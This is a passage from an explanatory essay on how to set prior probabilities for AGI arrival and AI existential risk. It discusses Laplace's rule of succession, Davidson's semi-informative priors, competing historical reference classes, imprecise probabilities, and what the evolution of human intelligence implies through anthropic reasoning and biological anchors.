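The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by attempts gives 100% after only three mornings, which is too confident. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first morning. Bayes' rule then gives the rule of succession: after n attempts with s successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three sunrises in three mornings, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

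For AGI, people usually count each year of research as an attempt, starting with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where the field began. By the end of 2026 seventy attempts have failed, so the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72. The chance that the next ten years all fail is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 10/81, or about 12%.

This estimate is less objective than it looks because it depends on when the counting starts. Davidson (2021) tried several other dates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Starting in 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as a human brain became affordable, now gives 27%. Starting with the industrial revolution in 1800 gives 4%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives about 0.1%.

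The starting probability also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting months instead of years makes almost no difference, but counting each researcher's year of work as a separate attempt raised Davidson's 2021 figure for AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%, because the number of researchers has grown so much that the sixteen years to 2036 would contain most of the attempts ever made.

The worst fault of Laplace's rule is its starting point. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knows a little about ambitious research projects knows that they rarely succeed in the first year.

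### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith also worked. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only two things each year: how much AI research people had done, and that nobody had built AGI. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to pay a human. He wanted to know what that person should believe in 2021. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams.)

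He replaced Laplace's 50% chance in the first year with a chance of 1/N. After n failed years, the chance for the next one is 1/(N + n), and multiplying out the failures as before gives

chance of AGI within m more years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The chance of success within the first N − 1 years is exactly 50%, so someone who picks 300 thinks that, as of 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within about 300 years.

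| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2026 | The same, after further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 58% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 46% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3% |

Everything now depends on N, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

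- Technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Successes are easier to find than failures, so he adjusted for that and took 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He thought this class the most relevant.
- Inventions that transformed work and society. He assumed that there had been two in history, which gave him an upper limit of 1/130.
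- Other ambitious technologies that people were working on in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, several would transform the world every decade, so he capped the figure at about 1/100.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. This class had the best data and, he thought, the least relevance.

He settled on 1/300, with anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, and called all four arguments fairly weak.

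Another input is how much each failed year should lower the estimate. Laplace's rule assumes one imaginary success, but that number can be changed, and a smaller one gives each failure more weight. Suppose a person starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and sees fifty failed years. The chance falls to 1/150 with one imaginary success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson preferred values between a half and one, and within that range the choice made little difference.

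He then adjusted the estimate for research effort. The American research workforce grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. Counting attempts as percentage increases in total research, rather than as years, gives AI more attempts per year than a typical field and raises the estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting them as percentage increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system raises it to about 15%.

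Davidson gave 30% of his initial weight to each of these three versions and the last 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. His final estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With cautious inputs throughout he got 1% and 5%, and with aggressive ones he got 18% and 35%.

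Davidson's most useful finding for this dispute is that seventy years of failure to build AGI are strong evidence only against someone who was very optimistic in 1956. The failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72 at Laplace's starting point, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 for someone who started at 1/300. A sceptic who gives AGI less than a 1% chance by 2036 therefore can't justify that figure from the failures alone. They would need either a starting chance below 1/920, which means having expected in 1956 to wait more than nine centuries, or some evidence that the model leaves out. The failures also add little support to doubts about whether AGI is possible at all. Davidson found that someone who began with a 20% belief that it was impossible, and otherwise started at 1/300, should have reached only 23% by 2020.

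### Objections, and what has happened since

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, objected that its final figure, then 7.3%, was much too precise for a vague question and such subjective inputs. Robin Hanson, in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), objected that the chance of success in Davidson's basic model is highest in the first year and falls every year after that. If the real chance is close to zero for decades and then large for a while, the model's errors will be worst for early dates such as 2036. Hanson would have trusted the model more for estimating a median date.

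Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the first years very unlikely. With the chance of success within a century held fixed, his 4.2% became 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. That suggests N matters more than the shape of the curve. But Davidson assumed that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing, and someone who can see that several are missing has good reason to choose a lower probability.

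A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the LessWrong copy of the Epoch AI guide, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" and called the whole approach useless. The phrase is a poor one, but we can still ask how long AGI should have seemed likely to take, before anyone had tried to build it.

Davidson calculated in advance how the five years since his estimate should change it. If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. In the simple version of the model, each year without AGI adds one to n, the number of years that have passed without it, and subtracts one from m, the number of years left until 2036, so the denominator stays the same. With a first-year chance of 1/300, each of those years takes 1/379, about a quarter of a percentage point, off the chance of AGI by 2036.

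A year without success lowers the probability by the same amount whether AI made spectacular progress that year or none. Davidson intended this, because he wanted a prior that people could combine with separate evidence about progress. The last column of the table adds some of that evidence, and people who agree on its strength still reach very different probabilities, as Ruth and Tom did.

His assumptions about spending are out of date. Working from computing power, he estimated a probability of 11% if the largest training run cost $100 million by 2036, and 20% if it cost $100 billion. Companies passed $100 million years ago.

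It is also no longer obvious that n is 70. The Dartmouth workshop was proposed to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Machines now use language and solve such problems every day, so on a generous reading the run of failures has ended. Davidson's definition requires AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and by that standard the run continues. Nilsson's standard of 80% of human jobs falls somewhere in between. Two people can therefore put different values of n into the same formula even if they agree about what current AI systems can do, and the formula is no use to someone who thinks AGI is already here.

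Davidson later went beyond the prior and built an economic model in which AI automates about 20% of cognitive work by around 2036 and AGI arrives by about 2040. He is now at the research organisation Forethought. His staff page there, *Tom Davidson*, lists a September 2026 article in which he argues that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

### Which past cases AI resembles

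A base rate for when AGI arrives doesn't tell us how it would affect the world, and the two sides look to quite different history for that. The best-known sceptical comparison is with electricity. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, treats AI as a general-purpose technology of the same kind. They don't think AI is unimportant, but they object that both utopians and pessimists treat it as "akin to a separate species" (reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

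*AI as Normal Technology* divides the life of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, language models are the invention and a code editor built on them is the innovation. Diffusion starts with individuals making simple apps, but people and organisations take much longer to change how they work. The essay puts the lag at decades in fields where mistakes are costly, because institutions and regulators limit the speed of adoption. High test scores show that methods are improving but are a poor guide to economic effects. On this view AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability brings sudden change.

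Governments have a stake in whether this is the right comparison. According to an Aalborg University course page, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, came from a team that thinks electricity is the wrong comparison. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote it, gives the main reply in *My AI Opinions*. He argues that companies adopted computers slowly because they had to hire IT departments and security experts and buy specialist software, whereas an AGI could do that work itself. A company could sign a contract one day, and the system could start fitting itself into the business the next and even train the staff. In a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, with whom it has also written a joint article, the team pointed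 to doctors, many of whom took up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, adds that using AI to speed up research inside AI companies is already a real-world effect, and probably the most important kind.

Alexander concedes that regulation is a very strong argument for a longer gap between AGI and its effects. That seems right for hospitals and courts, but it applies much less to AI research, where the company that builds the system also employs the people who would use it and needs few outsiders' permission. So the electricity comparison is weakest for AI research, which is where people worried about AI expect trouble to start.

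In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but objects to their inferring from gradual effects that AI is like past technologies. Almost any outcome could follow a gradual start. Narayanan and Kapoor have other grounds for their view, but the speed of adoption alone can't establish it.

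Sceptics also point to predicted technological disasters that never came. *Shots Fired in the Third War of Priors* lists overpopulation, peak oil and "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines would consume the planet. But counting failed predictions settles little by itself. Under Laplace's rule, three failures give the next prediction a 20% chance of coming true, and it takes 98 to bring that down to 1%. Most people could list 98 if they included religious prophecies of doom, but they would then have to decide whether those belong in the same category as a computer scientist's argument.

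The record has two other flaws. It cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Some predictions failed partly because people acted on them or invented a way out, as plant breeders did when food seemed likely to run short. That is a reason for hope about AI only if people do the equivalent work.

People worried about AI often choose a third comparison, the arrival of a more intelligent species. *Homo erectus* died out while *Homo sapiens* survived, but the few cases don't all point to extinction. Chimpanzees still exist, though their survival depends on what people do with their forests. The comparison is therefore better evidence for a loss of control than for extinction. It is also imperfect because no earlier species designed its successor, tested it, or had the chance to stop.

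Anyone unsure which comparison is right has to weight them, as Davidson did. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is zero if AI is like electricity and 50% if it is like a more intelligent species. Ruth's 20% then implies that she gives the species comparison a weight of 40%. Tom's 0.1% implies a weight of 0.2%, so he has to be 99.8% sure that the species comparison is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case for electricity, but it's hard to see how an argument about reference classes could justify that much confidence. Tom could still defend his number by arguing that even an AI more intelligent than humans would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

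### Whether this century is likely to be the pivotal one

Some sceptics set their starting probability by counting centuries rather than by looking at the history of technology. There have been a great many centuries and there may be many more, and at most one can be the most important, so the starting probability that it is this one is low. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this kind of argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gives the arithmetic in *Forecasting transformative AI*, and the argument was close to his own biggest source of hesitation.

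Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky's own estimate was far higher than any of these. He gave transformative AI, which he defined as AI powerful enough to bring about a new and qualitatively different future, about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrived, he put the chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in events at 50% or more. If that happened too, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these figures gives about 17%, and he put the chance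 that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%.

| Starting assumption | Prior for this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions of centuries, all alike | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million |
| 100,000 centuries, all alike | 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 centuries, all alike | 1 in 1,000 | 176 |
| Only the era of fast economic growth counts | 1 in 82 | 14 |

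He replied that the centuries are not all alike. For most of human history there were few people and hardly any technological progress, while civilisation went from its beginnings to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. He thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years. That is 100 centuries, so each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century when it happens. He accepted that this was still about a hundred times too low for his claim, and that evidence had to make up the difference.

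Some of that evidence doesn't involve AI. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and Karnofsky thinks it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. If the pivotal century must fall within this period of growth, there are only about 82 candidates, which gives the last row of the table. A sceptic will reasonably object that this condition already assumes much of what is in dispute. But the prior of 1 in 10 million has a similar problem. If civilisation will last for billions of years, people alive now are among its earliest members, and what early people do can affect everyone who comes later.

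The writer Freddie deBoer applied the argument to a single lifetime in 2024. If humanity lasts 300,000 years, a 100-year life covers about 0.03% of that time, so he thought it presumptuous to believe that one's own life overlaps with the most important period. Scott Alexander answered that population growth has spread people unevenly over those years, and that roughly 7% of everyone ever born is alive now. Counting people instead of years raises the starting probability by a factor of about 200, and the idea of an impartial prior doesn't determine which to count.

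An argument of this kind would also have led someone in 1780 to dismiss the industrial revolution. It deserves some weight because it would have been right in nearly every other century, but it can only set the amount of evidence needed. A likelihood ratio of 176 is high but not absurd, since three independent pieces of evidence with ratios of about 6 each would be enough.

Karnofsky responded in the same way to another argument for a low prior. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year. But growth has tended to accelerate over a much longer period, and one Open Philanthropy projection of that trend reached explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Economists who reviewed a companion report were much less convinced, and one put the probability of explosive growth at about zero. Choosing between the two periods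 raises Fisher and Severini's question about how much history to use, and neither period is clearly the right one.

The other ground is that technologists have always said human-level AI was close. Karnofsky thought expectations were too high from 1956 to about 1973, but that few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and that the boom of the early 1980s was about commercial software for narrow tasks. If he's right, the record of missed predictions that Plaisted cites is closer to one large error than a pattern of repeated ones.

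Some readers will want to wait until a mature field of experts agrees. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, admits that no such field exists and that the discussion is small and insular. He would act anyway, because there may not be time to wait, and because a person who always insists on consensus can never notice anything important early. This argument is a good reason to investigate an unusual claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true, because it applies equally well to false ones.

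### Refusing to give a single number

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways that forecasters might justify such a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. They can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. Or they can rely on judgement, but nobody can check how good their judgement is about events this rare, because even a long record of forecasts would include almost no such events.

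In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wants to supplement the single P(doom) number. His main example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown.

- The evidence that a star will come up covers one side of six. Lohn calls this Belief, and it is 1/6.
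- The evidence against a star covers two sides, so a star remains possible on the other four. He calls this Plausibility, and it is 4/6.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a person who has to name a probability might say 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show. Lohn divides an expert's position into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. An expert with shares of 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.1%, while one with shares of 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 has a probability of 25%. Both have the same amount of evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but the second expert's probability is 250 times higher because they think they have less evidence against it.

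Lohn claims only that it is mathematically possible for sceptics and worried experts to be related in this way, since nobody has asked them the extra questions. The method also gives awkward results when an analyst combines experts' views. Suppose two experts say 15% and 20%. If the rest of each one's view is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% with a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that these quantities may be no easier to estimate accurately than probabilities. He proposes that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

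Doubts about expressing probabilities as single numbers are much older than AI. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that nobody could give every probability a numerical value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Statisticians, psychologists and economists now use models of belief that replace a single number with a range or set of numbers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*). DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) argues that people should sometimes decline even to say whether one outcome is more likely than another.

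The usual reply is that people have to act, and their actions imply probabilities whether they state them or not. The philosopher Adam Elga turned this into an argument about betting in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. One bet loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose probability for the claim is a range from 10% to 80% may refuse the first bet because the claim might be likely and the second because it might be unlikely, and so miss the certain $5. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person offered the second bet would remember having refused the first, and that at least one version of their view never leads anyone to refuse both.

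Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, argued against using a single probability. He wanted to keep several probability distributions, each with its own weight, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Under four of five equally weighted distributions, AGI is far off, and under the fifth it is near. Investing is therefore worth 3/5 on average, compared with 1 for not investing, so someone who goes by averages wouldn't invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone following Halpern's rule would invest.

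In the example, investing pays on average only if the chance that AGI is near exceeds one third. A person who goes by averages and declines to invest therefore reveals that they put the chance below a third, even if they refuse to name a figure. Someone following Halpern's rule reveals less, since they may invest while thinking AGI is probably far off. Either way, the choice shows at most which side of a threshold the person's probability is on, but that is often enough to decide what to do. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting whenever the chance of an existential catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. Ruth and Tom should both support it because their probabilities are both above that threshold, although they differ by a factor of 200. Someone who won't give a probability only has to say whether they think the chance is above 1 in 10,000.

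## What the evolution of human intelligence says about building it in machines

Evolution produced human-level intelligence, which none of the past projects that forecasters use to set a prior for AGI has done. Natural selection has no foresight or goal, yet over about four billion years it led from single cells to people. Many who expect advanced AI conclude that engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too.

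The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces this to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban stops people from building it. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He sets aside John Searle's objection that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything, because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour and such a machine would still change the world.

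Few people in this dispute reject the first premise. The argument for the second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence to guide it, so people should in principle be able to build it much faster by using their own. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued along these lines since the 1970s, pointing out that birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people achieved it.

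Chalmers lists several ways to resist the evolutionary argument. Evolution might have needed outside help, a nonmechanical process, a history too complicated to copy (roughly Bentley's view of the brain), or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who thinks luck was essential has to reject the first premise instead of the second. This makes the argument clearer but doesn't establish how much luck evolution needed.

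### Why our own existence proves so little

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the possibility that human intelligence evolved by luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was.

Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under the "easy" one, every planet with life eventually produces human-level intelligence. Under the other, only one in a million does, because evolution has to find a very unlikely design. A sceptic gives the easy hypothesis a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

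The naive approach treats Earth as a planet picked at random from all those with life. The chance of finding intelligence there is 1 if intelligence evolves easily and one in a million if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is a million. Multiplying the sceptic's prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives 1,000,000 to 99, which raises the probability that intelligence evolves easily from 1% to 99.99%.

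But Earth was not picked at random. If intelligence had not evolved here, nobody would be here to do the calculation. Whoever does it will therefore find with probability 1, on both hypotheses, that intelligence evolved on their own planet. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the sceptic's probability stays at 1%. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point with a hypothesis on which only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence.

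The effect doesn't apply to every product of evolution. Bats and dolphins find their way by sonar, but people could easily have evolved on a planet without it. Someone who thinks sonar arises on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers can therefore treat its presence on Earth as ordinary evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the higher figure. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman imagines a naive engineer who sees that both sonar and intelligence evolved here and supposes that they are about equally hard, but only the estimate for sonar is sound.

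### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for selection effects, and the strength of the evolutionary argument depends on who is right. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare two rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of these rooms, knowing this setup.

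Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers you belong to. Waking up is no evidence about the coin, since somebody would wake up either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails.

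The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under this assumption, waking up makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels that advantage, leaving even odds. Shulman's slides compare the idea to a radio show that phones one random number after heads and a hundred after tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails, and supporters of the assumption think existing is like getting the call.

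The second rule changes the sceptic's calculation because it counts our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If that hypothesis implies a million times as many civilisations as the alternative, our existence favours it by a million to one.

| How the sceptic reasons | Likelihood ratio for "easy" | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet with life | 1,000,000 | 99.99% |
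| Self-sampling: Earth is a random planet with a civilisation | 1 | 1% |
| Self-indication: more observers make a hypothesis likelier | 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

The self-indication assumption, a respectable philosophical position, therefore restores the naive answer, though Shulman and Bostrom add some qualifications. Only observers with our evidence count, and we see a planet on which intelligence arrived late and a sky with no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved very quickly and often, fewer civilisations would see this. The assumption still gives a negligible probability to intelligence being extremely rare.

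The self-indication assumption is almost too powerful. Even if all the ordinary evidence made the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided someone initially gives that idea any probability above zero. Shulman calls it almost an a priori argument, because the data scarcely matter. A sceptic can reasonably keep a prior about machine intelligence despite a rule that settles so much about the universe with so little data, but then has to look at the details of evolution.

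### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Observer selection guarantees only that each step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our own ancestors. If a similar step also happened in another branch of life, observer selection cannot explain it.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual signalling and tool use. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

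If the one-in-a-million step lay between the first nervous systems and clever animals, as a sceptic might think, a second success on the same planet would also have a probability of about one in a million. It would be unsurprising if the step were easy. Octopuses alone would therefore give a likelihood ratio of hundreds of thousands against that version of the sceptic's view, on either rule about observers.

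The sceptic can move the difficult step somewhere else, and there are three places to put it:

- It could come before the common ancestor. Nervous systems like ours may have evolved only once, and some obscure feature of that worm may have made all later intelligence possible. Eyes show how this can happen. They evolved many times, but all of them use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.
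- It could come after crows and elephants. No other lineage has reached human ability, though that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent any others. People have already wiped out many species, and no other hominid survives.
- Crow or octopus intelligence may be a dead end. Chess programs beat people at chess with methods that don't extend to much else, and an octopus's brain might be limited in the same way.

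Luck in the environment could also have helped every lineage at once. The asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago opened the way for both large mammals and modern birds, so crows, elephants and people may not be wholly independent cases of intelligence evolving.

The timing of evolution gives a different kind of evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for a little over a billion more, so intelligence arrived about 80% of the way through. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this points to intelligence being rare. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star like the sun, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would arise early in their planet's history, and ours did not. It is therefore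 probably much longer, which means that few planets ever produce intelligence. But Carter's conclusion also depends on a prior, because someone who began by thinking that a few billion years was a natural length of time would have no need to accept it.

The timing of evolution can also limit estimates of how many unlikely steps it took. Robin Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, where the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most attempts fail. In the rare successes, the three hardest locks all seem to take about the same time, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time. The time left after the last lock also tends to be about as long as each hard lock took.

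An evolutionary step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps in a time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so in the first 80% of the habitable period is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven (the number Hanson reached), about 1% for twenty, and about one in five billion for a hundred. Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps.

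The limit on the number of hard steps depends on the estimate of how long Earth will stay habitable. If some other disaster were going to end complex life in 100 million years, twenty hard steps would be quite likely to leave a gap as short as ours between the arrival of humans and that end. The method also estimates only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Observers who exist because a step happened in time would see about the same timing whether that step usually takes ten billion years or ten trillion, so a single step of almost any difficulty remains possible.

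Evolution is less likely to have taken several hard steps recently. If there were seven hard steps and the last has just happened, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. AI researchers don't have to repeat the early steps, because they already have computers and don't need cells. If the hard step was the origin of life or of cells with complex internal structure, it makes planets with intelligent life rare without making AI hard.

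Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there is moderate support for the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, which seems fair. A sceptic can still argue that evolution needed one rare step in the design of the brain, either in the earliest neurons or in the last stage that separated people from other apes. To apply the argument to machines, even someone who rules out both must assume that whatever evolved fairly easily is not extremely hard to engineer. Shulman and Bostrom note that evidence for this assumption has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Engineers easily outdid evolution at fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, but evolution also produced living cells, which nobody had built from raw chemicals when Shulman and Bostrom were writing.

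### What it would cost to rerun evolution

A more direct version of the argument does not depend on clever engineers. If evolution can produce intelligence by copying, varying and selecting, a large enough computer running the same kind of search should produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how large that computer would have to be.

One estimate of the computation needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems starts with about 10¹⁹ living insects and generously gives each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which the estimate multiplies by ten to include all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second it simulates. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, and a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons for that long would therefore take about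 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

Their published range was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The lower figure looks like a slip, because their crudest neuron model gives 10³⁴ per second. They thought that even a century of steady improvement in computers would not close the gap.

Engineers could avoid much of the computation needed to simulate evolution. Most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, and much of it came from contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing the same lethal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom said the reduction might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they had no good way to choose. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. It also assumes that one planet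 was enough. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a faithful rerun would need about a million planets, so the selection effect multiplies the computation required.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put a similar estimate at the top of a range. She asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to pay for it as methods improved, chips got cheaper and budgets grew. For the first question she used six "biological anchors", which Epoch AI describes as different readings of how much computation went into "training" the human brain:

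- The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra's median was about 10⁴¹ operations.
- The lifetime anchor is what one human brain performs while growing up. The direct figure is about 10²⁷, but the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and her median was about 10²⁸. She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.
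- The genome anchor takes the size of the human genome as a guide to how large the AI has to be, and then estimates the cost of training it.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a system that uses about as much computation as a brain when it runs. They differ in how long a stretch of behaviour each lesson has to cover, from seconds to years.

Ajeya Cotra reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that all six of her estimates of the computing power needed for transformative AI were much too low. Her combined forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

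| | Operations in total | Compared with 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020 | 10²³ | 1/10,000 |
| Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records | 5 × 10²⁶ | half |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | about the same |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 10 times |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 300 quadrillion times |

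The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Epoch AI, and the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from the New York Times, via Michael Parekh's newsletter. Later work has shifted the evolution anchor only slightly. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt argued from thermodynamics that it could be at most 2 × 10⁴⁰. They also objected that any conversion of arithmetic into intelligence is abstract and that some of the inputs span many orders of magnitude.

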